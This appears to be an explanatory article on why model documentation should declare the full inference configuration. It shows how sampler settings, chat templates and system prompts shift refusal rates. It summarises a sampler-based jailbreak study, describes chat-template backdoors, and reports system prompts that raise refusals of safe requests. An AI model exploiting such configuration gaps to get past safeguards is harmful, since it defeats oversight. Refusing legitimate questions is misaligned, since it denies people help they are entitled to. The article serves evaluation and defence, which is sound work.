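# Declaring the full inference configuration in model documentation and safety claims

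## What is an inference configuration?

A large language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training fixes. Developers call one fixed set of weights a checkpoint. To generate text from a checkpoint, someone has to load it into a program, choose how that program turns a conversation into input, and choose how it picks words from the scores the model produces. The inference configuration is everything that determines the model's output besides the weights and the user's message. It includes the inference engine (the program that loads the checkpoint and generates text) and its version, the numerical precision of the arithmetic, the chat template, the system prompt, and the sampler settings. The same checkpoint can run under many different configurations.

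Developers describe a checkpoint to outsiders in a model card. Hugging Face, which hosts many downloadable models, says in its guide *Model Cards* that a card should cover the model's intended uses and limits, training, datasets and evaluation results. A safety claim is a statement, offered with evidence, that a model or system stays within some limit of harmful behaviour. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, and some now cover models and datasets.

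If a model card reports "2% harmful answers" on a set of hostile prompts, the figure describes the weights as run in a particular engine, with a particular template and settings, because nobody can test weights alone. A deployed assistant may also wrap the model in document search, tools and output filters, in which case a claim about "the model" may really describe the whole assembly, as the essay *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* argues. We need to know what each part does to decide what the card must name for the figure to be meaningful to a reader who runs the same checkpoint another way.

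### From the message to the scores

A hardware shop might have a chat assistant on its website. A customer asks, "How do I open a door lock without the key?" The shop uses a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the customer's message, to tell the model to help customers with tools and fittings.

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its vocabulary. The chat template, a small program that normally comes with the model, turns the list of messages into one such sequence. The system prompt comes first, then the question, with special tokens around them to mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which descend from the same base model but use different markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct uses a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while Zephyr-7B uses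 a role marker before every speaker's turn. The guide warns that such models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Many templates also end the sequence with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the customer's question instead of answering it.

The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. Some tokenizers also add a token to mark the beginning of the text, and if the template has already added one, the model receives it twice. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, a study of how engines alter benchmark scores, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found that the engine Ollama added this token even when they had applied the template themselves and asked for raw input.

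Next the engine runs the numbers through the weights. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026, including vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama. The engine computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token a more likely continuation. The vocabulary can be large; *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) used roughly 250,000 tokens. In exact arithmetic, the logits would depend only on the weights and the input sequence. Real engines round, and they add up long sums in different orders and at different precisions, so the logits differ slightly from one engine to another. When the choice between tokens is close, a slight difference can change which one is chosen. Because the engine feeds each chosen token back in before computing the next, one changed token can change the rest of the answer.

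### From the scores to a token

The sampler picks the next token. First it has to turn logits into probabilities, and the usual formula, which Keskar and colleagues give, has one adjustable number in it, the temperature T. If x_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(x_i / T) / Σ_j exp(x_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and favours the leading token. A temperature above 1 narrows them. As T approaches 0 all the probability moves to the leader, which gives greedy decoding: always take the most probable token. Users normally request it as temperature 0.

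Suppose the shop's model has only two possible first tokens, "Sorry", which opens a refusal, and "First", which opens a set of instructions. If the logit for "Sorry" is 2 higher than the logit for "First", the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(2 / T)) that the model complies.

| Temperature | Refuses | Complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% |

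The weights are the same in every row. A developer who tested at temperature 0.5 could truthfully report 2% compliance, while a deployer who ran the same checkpoint at temperature 2 would see about 27%. Raising the temperature can also lower compliance: on a prompt where complying leads by 2 logits, the two columns swap, and going from 0.5 to 2 cuts compliance from 98.2% to 73.1%. A real set of test prompts includes both kinds, so no one can tell from the formula alone whether overall compliance will rise or fall.

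Temperature rarely works alone. Drawing from the full distribution gave incoherent text when Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They blamed the tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but add up. Several settings cut the tail off or otherwise reshape the distribution:

- Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens.
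- Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p drops every token whose probability falls below a set fraction of the leader's.
- A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

After a cut the sampler rescales the surviving probabilities so that they sum to 1.

The same repetition penalty value can have different effects on different models. Keskar and colleagues divided the logit of a repeated token by a factor of about 1.2. Division would raise a negative logit, so current engines divide positive logits and multiply negative ones, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. But *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every logit changes the penalty's effect,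 even though it leaves the unpenalised probabilities the same. In the shop example, if the model has refused once and the customer asks again, "Sorry" counts as a repeat. With logits of 3 for "Sorry" and 1 for compliance, a penalty of 1.2 lowers "Sorry" to 2.5, and at temperature 1 compliance rises from 11.9% to 18.2%. With logits of 13 and 11, the unpenalised odds are identical, but the penalty lowers "Sorry" to 10.8, and compliance rises to 54.2%.

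Setting the temperature to 0 does not prevent this. The vLLM sampler applies penalties before it makes the greedy choice, so in the second case it would pick "First" every time.

Anyone who doesn't change these settings gets the engine's defaults. The two columns below come from vLLM's documentation and Debian's August 2026 manual page for llama.cpp's server, *llama-server*.

| Setting | vLLM default | llama.cpp default |
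|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Top-k | off | 40 |
| Top-p | off | 0.95 |
| Min-p | off | 0.05 |
| Repetition penalty | off | off |
| Longest answer | 16 tokens | no limit |

The shop's model would comply 11.9% of the time in vLLM and 7.6% in llama.cpp on these defaults. Ollama, by contrast, applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, which Pape and colleagues discovered while investigating its low scores on a mathematics benchmark.

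### Tested, recommended and deployed configurations

People often confuse three configurations of the same checkpoint. The tested configuration is the one used to measure a published result. The recommended configuration is the one the developer suggests. The deployed configuration is the one users interact with.

Evaluators choose their configuration to suit the experiment. Pape and colleagues wanted to isolate the engine's effect, so they used greedy decoding at 16-bit precision, sent one request at a time, and capped answers at 2,048 tokens for ordinary models and 32,768 for models that reason at length before answering. This is a sound way to compare engines, but few people chat with a model under those conditions. Evaluation software also leaves many choices to the evaluator. For example, lm-evaluation-harness, a program for running benchmarks, has separate options for applying the chat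 template and adding a system prompt.

The repository for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model that Meta offers for download, includes a file that recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, according to *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?*, a help page from Together AI, which hosts other developers' models. These two values do not fully determine the output probabilities, because engines apply them in different orders, and Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* notes that the order of samplers shapes the final distribution. vLLM applies temperature first. In the two-option example, a temperature of 0.6 raises the probability of refusal to 96.6%, which exceeds 0.9, so top-p discards the other option and the model never complies. llama.cpp applies temperature last by default, so top-p acts on the original 88.1%. Because that is below 0.9, top-p keeps both options,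 and the model complies 3.4% of the time.

The deployed configuration may match neither the evaluated one nor the recommended one. Engines differ in which values take priority. Modular's engine uses the user's values first, then the developer's recommendation, then its own defaults. A hobbyist who runs a checkpoint in llama.cpp may end up with a temperature of 0.8. If the hobbyist names a repository but no particular file, llama.cpp also looks first for a copy of the weights compressed to roughly four bits per number. So a checkpoint's harmful-answer rate could be measured at temperature 0 while its developer recommends 0.6 and its users run it at 0.8, with compressed weights and a system prompt that no evaluator saw. For the shop's question, the chance of compliance would be zero in the test, zero or 3.4% under the recommendation, and 7.6% in use, before counting any effect of the compression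 or the prompt.

### Who controls which part

How far the three drift apart depends on who runs the model.

| Part | Hosted by its developer | Hosted by a third party | Downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, version, precision | Developer | Host | User |
| Chat template | Developer | Host | User |
| System prompt | Developer in its own app, customer through the programming interface | Customer | User |
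| Sampler settings | Mostly the developer, on recent models | Customer, with the host's defaults | User |

When users run a downloaded model themselves, its developer can only recommend an inference configuration. For example, llama.cpp's server lets users replace the chat template, reorder the samplers, lower the precision of stored intermediate results, load add-on weights, or write the opening words of the model's answer.

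Developers who host their own models have been moving the other way. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model one version behind the current one, returns an error if a customer asks for a non-default temperature or top-p or tries to supply the start of the answer, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for calling many providers' models. OpenAI's GPT-5 supported only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message that a user posted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. Customers get new settings instead. OpenAI lets them choose a reasoning effort, which governs how much the model thinks before it answers, and on some models a "standard" or "pro" mode. The defaults and permitted values vary by model, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set the effort to "none". These settings are also part of the inference configuration.

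An inference configuration also includes any filters around the model. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as having the same capabilities, but Fable 5 comes with safety classifiers (separate checks that can cause a request to be refused) and Mythos 5 does not. The rate of harmful answers measured on Fable 5 through Anthropic's service therefore depends partly on those classifiers.

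Third-party hosting splits control of the configuration among more parties. Together AI takes a model's defaults from the developer's file. If the file doesn't specify a value, Together AI passes none, and the engine's own default applies. Routers, which forward each request to one of several hosts, add another party. Pape and colleagues counted 28 routers among their 200 systems. A router may accept a setting that has no effect. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the model no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k and that the values "will be ignored". Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its own reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models. An evaluator who used that setting before then and reported "effort: high" described the request accurately, but the setting never reached the model.

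## Which files in a model repository record the configuration?

Developers publish downloadable checkpoints in a repository, a folder with a version history, usually on Hugging Face. The repository contains the weights and a few small files that record part of the inference configuration. Inference engines load most of these files automatically, so the settings affect even users who never open them.

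| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| config.json | The shape of the network, such as its number of layers, and the compression method, if any |
| generation_config.json | Sampler settings, length limits and the tokens that end an answer |
| tokenizer_config.json | Tokenizer settings and, in older repositories, the chat template |
| chat_template.jinja | The chat template, in newer repositories |
| A GGUF file | The weights and most of the above in a single file, for llama.cpp and similar engines |

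### Sampler settings in generation_config.json

Meta's generation_config.json for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct has six entries:

- `bos_token_id` is the number of the token that begins a text.
- `eos_token_id` lists three tokens, any of which ends the answer.
- `do_sample` is true, which tells the engine to draw tokens at random instead of decoding greedily.
- `temperature` is 0.6.
- `top_p` is 0.9.
- `transformers_version` is the version of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, that wrote the file.

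According to Hugging Face's *Generation*, the reference page for these settings, Transformers decodes greedily unless `do_sample` is true. If Meta had left out the `do_sample` line, Transformers users would have got greedy decoding despite the temperature of 0.6.

The page lists dozens of other possible fields. `max_new_tokens` limits the length of the answer, and `repetition_penalty` sets the penalty on repeated tokens. `suppress_tokens` bans chosen tokens, and `sequence_bias` raises or lowers the odds of chosen phrases. Either of the last two could shift a refusal rate as much as temperature can, so a declaration that gives only temperature and top-p may omit an important setting.

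Older models kept generation settings such as temperature in config.json, next to the number of layers. Transformers still has a function, `from_model_config`, that builds a generation configuration from a model's config.json, and a few fields still take their defaults from that file. The two kinds of value belong apart because changing the number of layers breaks the model, whereas anyone can change the temperature and still get fluent text. Because generation settings are so easy to change, generation_config.json is weak evidence of how anyone ran the model.

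### When the request, the file and the engine disagree

Engines generally follow the same order of precedence as Modular's: the user's request, then the repository, then the engine's own default. A value the operator sets when starting the engine ranks below the request and above the repository. In llama.cpp's server, for example, a temperature in the request overrides the one given at launch, as *Sampling args in llama-server* explains.

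If the file contains `max_new_tokens`, vLLM limits every request to the server to that length, so a user can't ask for a longer answer. This could affect a safety test, because an answer may be cut off before the part that a grader would count as harmful.

The engines differ in how they read the file and in what they do about missing values.

| Engine | Source of the developer's values | How to turn them off | Defaults for missing values |
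|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (late 2025) | generation_config.json | Supply another configuration | Temperature 1, top-k 50 |
| vLLM | generation_config.json | `--generation-config vllm` | Temperature 1, no cuts |
| SGLang | generation_config.json | `--sampling-defaults openai` | Temperature 1, no cuts |
| llama.cpp | Values inside the GGUF file | Override each value with a flag | Temperature 0.8, top-k 40, top-p 0.95, min-p 0.05 |

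vLLM's option also accepts a folder, in which case the engine reads a generation_config.json from there. Another option, `--override-generation-config`, replaces individual values and leaves the rest of the file in force. vLLM's *Generative Models* describes the same default for people who call the engine from their own Python code, which is how many evaluators run it. SGLang lists temperature, top-p, top-k and min-p as the settings that take the model's values. OpenVINO, Intel's engine, can load the file from a path that the user supplies. Ollama packages models in its own format, with settings in separate JSON files.

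The last column of the table matters because most files set only a few values. Suppose a developer recommends only a temperature of 0.6, and the hardware shop's model is given a prompt on which "Sorry" leads by 3.5 logits. In vLLM or SGLang, the model complies about 0.3% of the time. llama.cpp adds its own top-p of 0.95 and applies it before temperature. At that point "Sorry" has 97% of the probability, so top-p removes the alternative and the model never complies. Although all three engines follow the developer's recommendation, sending the prompt a thousand times would produce about three harmful answers in vLLM or SGLang and none in llama.cpp.

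Engine versions differ too. In version 0.7.2, vLLM ignored the file unless the user asked for it, according to a comment in vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling*. By version 0.8.3, the server applied it by default, according to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*. With Llama 3.3's file and the earlier 2-logit lead for "Sorry", upgrading would reduce the shop's compliance rate from 11.9% to zero, even if the operator typed the same command both times.

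The change surprised some users. The file for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, set top-k to 1 and top-p to 0.001. With top-k at 1, the model always picks the most likely token, so raising the temperature has no effect. An evaluator who asked for ten varied answers at temperature 1 without also resetting top-k would have got essentially the same answer ten times, and might have concluded that the model's refusals were very stable.

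Evaluators can also lose a setting through a typing error. Hugging Face warns that its function for loading a generation configuration ignores misspelt arguments, so an evaluator's script might contain a value that the library never used. A safer record would be the full set of values after the engine has resolved every conflict.

### Where the chat template is stored

For several years, Hugging Face's library saved the chat template as a string inside tokenizer_config.json. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B stores its template this way. A script in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* downloads the file and extracts the template and the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. The script then runs the template with `enable_thinking`, a switch that turns the model's reasoning on or off. The template also controls which of the model's earlier reasoning is kept in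 a long conversation.

A vLLM operator can set the switch for the whole server, and a user can override it in a request, so its value isn't part of the template's text. Two evaluators with identical copies of tokenizer_config.json can therefore send the model different token sequences. A declaration has to include both the template and the values passed to it.

Newer repositories put the chat template in its own file, chat_template.jinja. A repository can hold more than one template. For example, *multi_template_test*, a test repository by Rocketknight1, a Hugging Face employee, has a chat_template.jinja and a separate folder for additional templates. Some models have one template for conversations with tools and another for those without, so the statement "We used the model's chat template" can be true but ambiguous.

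For some models, the inference engine formats the conversation with other code instead of the repository's template. vLLM builds prompts for Kimi K3 with its own Python code and has a special prompt encoder for DeepSeek V4.1. For Cohere models, it uses a separate library with two formats, and its documentation warns that choosing the wrong one "silently produces a prompt the model wasn't trained on". The model usually still writes text but stops producing citations, tool calls or reasoning. In these cases, the engine's version determines the prompt format, and no file in the repository records it.

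### Metadata inside a GGUF file

GGUF puts the weights and the settings in one file. Before the weights comes a list of named values, called metadata. The format's specification, from the ggml project, includes these:

- `general.file_type` gives the numerical format of most of the weights.
- `general.quantization_version` gives the version of the compression format.
- A context length, under the name of the model's architecture, gives the longest input the developer trained the model on.
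- Several `tokenizer` values hold the vocabulary and the special tokens.
- `tokenizer.chat_template` holds the template.

The специfication is meant to put everything needed to load a model in the file. But reproducing a model's behaviour takes more information than loading it, and the specification's section on prompting is still a to-do note.

Teo (2025) added sampler settings to llama.cpp later, in November 2025, under names that begin with `general.sampling`. The program that converts a model to GGUF now copies the values from generation_config.json, and the person converting the model can replace them. GGUF files made before the change lack these values unless someone has added them since.

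Teo tried the feature on a small DeepSeek model with a temperature of 0.6 in its metadata. llama.cpp logs that temperature as it loads the file, then the start of the chat template, and then the sampler settings it will use and their order. The log is a better record than the file because it includes the defaults that llama.cpp filled in.

One reviewer of the change objected to those defaults. He argued that llama.cpp should switch off every sampler that the developer hasn't set, as vLLM does and Transformers mostly does. That would remove the disagreement in the 3.5-logit example. But he conceded that it would disrupt existing users, and that trying to reach full agreement might be futile because engines don't support the same samplers.

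GGUF improves on generation_config.json in one respect, by including a field for the order of the samplers. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a review of the format by the maker of another engine, welcomes the field but notes that many files omit it and rely on llama.cpp's default order.

llama.cpp can also read a file called preset.ini from a Hugging Face repository, which lets a publisher set the engine's options for a particular model. llama.cpp supports this only when the user names the repository with the `-hf` option. Someone who downloads the GGUF file alone and opens it from disk won't get those settings.

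### What the files leave out

A reader with all of these files would still lack several things needed to reproduce a safety result.

The `transformers_version` entry records the version of the Transformers library that wrote the file, not the inference engine or version used to run the model. Someone may have run the safety tests in vLLM a year later.

The repository records the precision at which the developer stored the weights, but an operator can choose another precision at launch. vLLM's automatic setting runs 32-bit checkpoints at 16 bits. A GGUF file records the format of each block of weights, but users can lower the precision of the intermediate results.

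No standard field is meant to record the system prompt used in the tests. A template can insert a default system prompt when the caller provides none, but the evaluator may have provided one.

The generation_config.json file can specify a repetition penalty. If it doesn't, the engine applies its own default. An Ollama user, for example, then gets Ollama's penalty, which the developer's files don't record.

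Models write tool calls in different formats, and the engine needs code to recognise each one. GGUF has no field for recording which format a model uses. If an engine fails to recognise a harmful tool call, the action never happens, and the model may look safer in the test than it would in an engine that parses the call correctly.

A temperature of 0.6 in generation_config.json could be the setting used in the safety tests, the setting that gives the best answers, or a leftover from another model. In the discussion of Teo's change, a llama.cpp maintainer said some developers' values were probably "just copy-pasted from somewhere". People also propose changes for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Update generation_config.json*, chriswritescode suggested editing one model's file to stop the model from looping in SGLang. That request was closed, but a developer who accepted a similar one would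 change the sampler settings for many users without rerunning any tests.

A developer could fill the last gap with one sentence in the model card: "We ran the safety tests with the values in generation_config.json at commit [identifier]." A commit is a saved state of the repository, and its identifier always refers to that state. A branch name can later refer to a different commit, and Transformers loads the "main" branch by default. vLLM lets operators choose the weights and tokenizer versions separately, so the card would need to identify both if they differ.

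### Why a template needs a hash

Chat templates are programs written in Jinja, a language with loops, conditions and variables. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long. The engine runs the template each time someone adds a message. A template can insert or delete text, or treat some messages differently from others.

People edit chat templates without changing the weights. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* offers modified templates for Qwen models and includes instructions for replacing the originals in vLLM and LM Studio, a desktop application. Debian distributes a tool that makes a copy of a GGUF file with a different template. vLLM accepts a replacement at launch, and an operator can also let users send their own template with each request, though this is disabled by default. Most of these edits are probably repairs, but "Qwen's chat template" could mean the original or any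 modified version, and a safety result for one may not hold for another. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that altered templates can introduce hidden behaviour, and editing one requires no access to the model's training.

A cryptographic hash can identify the exact template. It is a short string that a standard formula, such as SHA-256, computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and finding a different text with the same hash is not feasible in practice. If a model card gives the hash of the template used in the safety tests, a deployer can compare it with the hash of their own template. A match shows that the templates are identical, though they could still be harmful.

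A hash of the weights doesn't cover the template when the template is in a separate file. Hashing a whole GGUF file does cover the template, but a mismatch could come from a change to the weights, the template or the spelling of a word in the description. A commit identifier covers every file in the repository, but it doesn't show whether the operator replaced the template at launch.

The developer should hash the text of the template that the engine ran. Hashing the file that contains it can give false alarms, because the same template is stored as different bytes in `tokenizer_config.json`, where line breaks are written as `\n`, than in `chat_template.jinja`. Changing a single space in the text will also change the hash, which is useful because a space can change the tokens that the model receives.

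The hash should be reported with the engine's name and version, because Transformers, llama.cpp and NobodyWho each use a different program to run Jinja. The values passed to the template should also be reported, because two evaluators could publish the same hash for Qwen3's template when one had tested the model with reasoning on and the other with it off.

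## Do safety results change with sampler settings and prompts?

Sampler settings and prompts can change a safety result by anything from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 90 points. The largest change comes from an early study, *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), which tested 11 open models from the LLaMA 2, Vicuna, Falcon and MPT families on harmful requests. The study kept the weights and the wording of the requests fixed and varied how the models generated text, mainly through temperature, top-k and top-p. On some models, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 0% to more than 95%.

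The sampler caused only part of the increase. The attack also left out the system prompt, which for LLaMA 2 told the model to avoid harmful content. Dropping it made some models comply more often even under greedy decoding. Huang and colleagues also ran each request under many settings and used a classifier trained on human preference data to pick the most harmful answer, which gave each request dozens of chances to succeed. The 95% is therefore the success rate of an attacker who controls the configuration and can keep trying. Someone who used one of those settings once would have seen a lower rate.

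Two later papers cite this result to justify opposite test designs. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models at temperature 0 with no system prompt, which keeps sampling noise out of the comparison. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests most of its models under several sampler settings.

### Repeated answers to one request

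Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model changes its answer to the same request. The study used 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, without the attack strings used to get round refusals. Each of four models with 7 to 12 billion weights answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the sampler's random draws. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

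The table gives the percentage of requests that received more than one label.

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The last column, 18% to 28%, includes requests with just one partial answer among 19 refusals, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the requests swung between refusal and compliance. The figure also grows with the number of tries. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, 20 independent tries will include at least one compliance about 64% of the time. By Larsen's stricter measure, which counts a request as unstable only if fewer than 16 of the 20 answers share a label, 6.7% to 12.0% of requests were unstable.

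Some answers changed even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding on the graphics processors and partly to the judge. At least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 came from the judge alone.

The unstable requests were mostly borderline. In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that this reflects model uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. Results on a benchmark with many copyright requests would therefore vary more with sampler settings than results on one about self-harm, even for the same model.

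Higher temperatures made answers less predictable but did not make the models more compliant on average. The compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0. Larsen warns that the low rate may reflect incoherent answers rather than better refusals.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. An evaluator who tests at temperature 0 can usually rely on one answer per request, but a deployer who runs the model at 1.0 can't assume that each user will get the same answer.

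### What temperature does to the overall rate

A safety claim usually reports an average over many requests, so changes in individual answers may cancel out. The effect of temperature on the average varies by model.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two datasets of ordinary questions and answers, repeating each training run with five seeds. They then sent the models the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The Llama models always gave more harmful answers on average at 0.7, but temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral models.

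Even for Llama, the results from the five seeds overlapped between the two temperatures, so a researcher who trained only one copy might have reached the opposite conclusion. In the most extreme case, changing only the training seed moved the harmful-answer rate from 73% to 82%. Fraser and colleagues also note that the papers introducing safety benchmarks used temperatures of 0.01, 0.7 and 1.0, which makes their results hard to compare.

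Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested one version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, at a wider range of temperatures in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They collected one answer to each of 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, another safety benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer was unsafe. The last column gives the percentage of SORRY-Bench requests that SORRY-Bench's own judge considered fulfilled.

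| Temperature | Cut | SORRY-Bench unsafe (%) | AILuminate unsafe (%) | SORRY-Bench fulfilled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | top-p 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 14.7 |
| 0.3 | top-p 0.9 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| 0.7 | top-p 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 12.2 |
| 1.0 | top-p 0.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 15.6 |
| 1.0 | top-k 50 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 16.3 |
| 1.0 | min-p 0.1 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| 1.3 | top-p 0.9 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 5.7 |
| 1.6 | top-p 0.9 | 5.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |

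The unsafe rate stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% on SORRY-Bench and between 5.2% and 6.4% on AILuminate at temperatures up to 1.0. At 1.3 it more than doubled on both. But SORRY-Bench's own judge counted fewer fulfilled requests at 1.3 and none at 1.6, where the text was too garbled to be useful. Part of the increase at 1.3 may therefore come from garbled text that the other judge labeled unsafe but SORRY-Bench's judge did not count as fulfilling the request.

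Latif and colleagues also did a separate greedy run of the same checkpoint with the same settings. That run gave unsafe rates of 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and 4.8% on AILuminate, instead of 3.9% and 5.4%. Only 63% and 55% of the answers were identical between the two runs. The 0.9-point gap on SORRY-Bench, which comes from about four answers, is nearly as large as the 1.1-point spread across the settings up to temperature 1.0. On AILuminate, the 0.6-point gap is half of the 1.2-point spread. Much of the apparent difference between those settings could therefore be noise.

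Noise of this kind can reverse a conclusion. In another experiment, the same researchers gave VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, additional safety training. One retrained version looked 3.0 points worse than the original in a first greedy evaluation and 5.5 points better in a second with the same recorded settings. For their main comparison, the researchers switched to sampling eight answers per request at temperature 0.6.

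*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (March 2026) found a clearer effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues applied their safety training method, PreSafe, to two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion weights, then varied temperature, top-p and top-k. The attack success rate generally rose as sampling became more random, and temperature had the largest effect. On WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past refusals, the rate climbed sharply above temperature 0.8. On StrongReject, a set of more direct requests, the 8B model resisted better than the 7B model. The study plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

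Hosted models varied much less. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them under four settings with temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3. Each of the 61 combinations of model and settings answered 315 harmful requests ten times in each of ten languages, and GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million answers. The variation in a model's overall unsafe rate between settings ranged from 0.26 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 2.51 for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all models and settings, the rate ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%, so the choice of model mattered far more than the sampler settings.

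Even so, the same model did not always fail on the same requests under different settings. Agreement between settings ranged from 0.48 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. As in the two-option example, changes in opposite directions can leave the average almost unchanged.

### System prompts and the willingness to refuse

A system prompt can change a refusal rate by helping the model tell harmful requests from safe ones, or by making it refuse more requests of every kind. A test that contains only harmful requests can't distinguish these effects.

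Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated them with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study decisions. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

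d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate harmful requests from safe ones. A lower c means the model is more willing to refuse any request, harmful or safe.

The experiment gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts, which covered eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests, each at three levels of detail and in three wordings. Every model refused more readily under the prompts that prioritised refusal than under those that prioritised answering. Average c was 0.302 under the refusal prompts and 0.553 under the answering prompts. The effect on d′ was smaller and less consistent. More detailed instructions also lowered c without reliably changing d′.

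For a model with a d′ of 2.36, which is close to the average, those two values of c correspond to the following refusal rates:

| Priority in the system prompt | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | 73.5% | 4.2% |
| Refusing | 81.0% | 6.9% |

A developer who reported only the first column could present the second prompt as a safety improvement. People with harmless questions, like the hardware shop's locked-out customer, would be among those worse off.

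The evidence is weaker for the most capable models. The ten open models answered 850 requests under each prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, judged the answers. A human checked 105 answers from the three frontier models and agreed with the final labels on 72.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) shows a larger effect from a safety prompt. Its evaluation used XSTest, which pairs 250 safe requests that look dangerous with 200 similar requests that are unsafe. With the safety prompt, one model's refusals of unsafe requests rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, and its refusals of safe ones rose from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the formulas above, d′ rises only from 1.34 to 1.50 while c falls from 0.44 to −0.04, so most of the change is again a greater tendency to refuse.

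A model trained with a safety prompt can also look safer in training than it is without the prompt. Latif and colleagues retrained VibeThinker-3B with a system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests, then tested it without one, because users of downloaded models may not include it. One training method, GRPO, earned the highest reward with the prompt present. Without the prompt, its unsafe rate was 15.2%, almost the same as the original model's 15.4%. The test requests and sampler settings also differed from those in training, so the missing prompt may not be the only reason for the poor result. Still, anyone relying on the training rewards would have expected a safety improvement that barely appeared in the test.

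### Chat templates and the reasoning switch

A model learns to refuse in conversations with a particular format and may refuse less reliably in another. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that departing from the expected chat template could make eight leading models of the time give unintended answers. Fraser and colleagues list model-specific templates among the factors known to change benchmark scores. An evaluator who formats prompts incorrectly may therefore be measuring a weakness that users of the correct template would rarely encounter.

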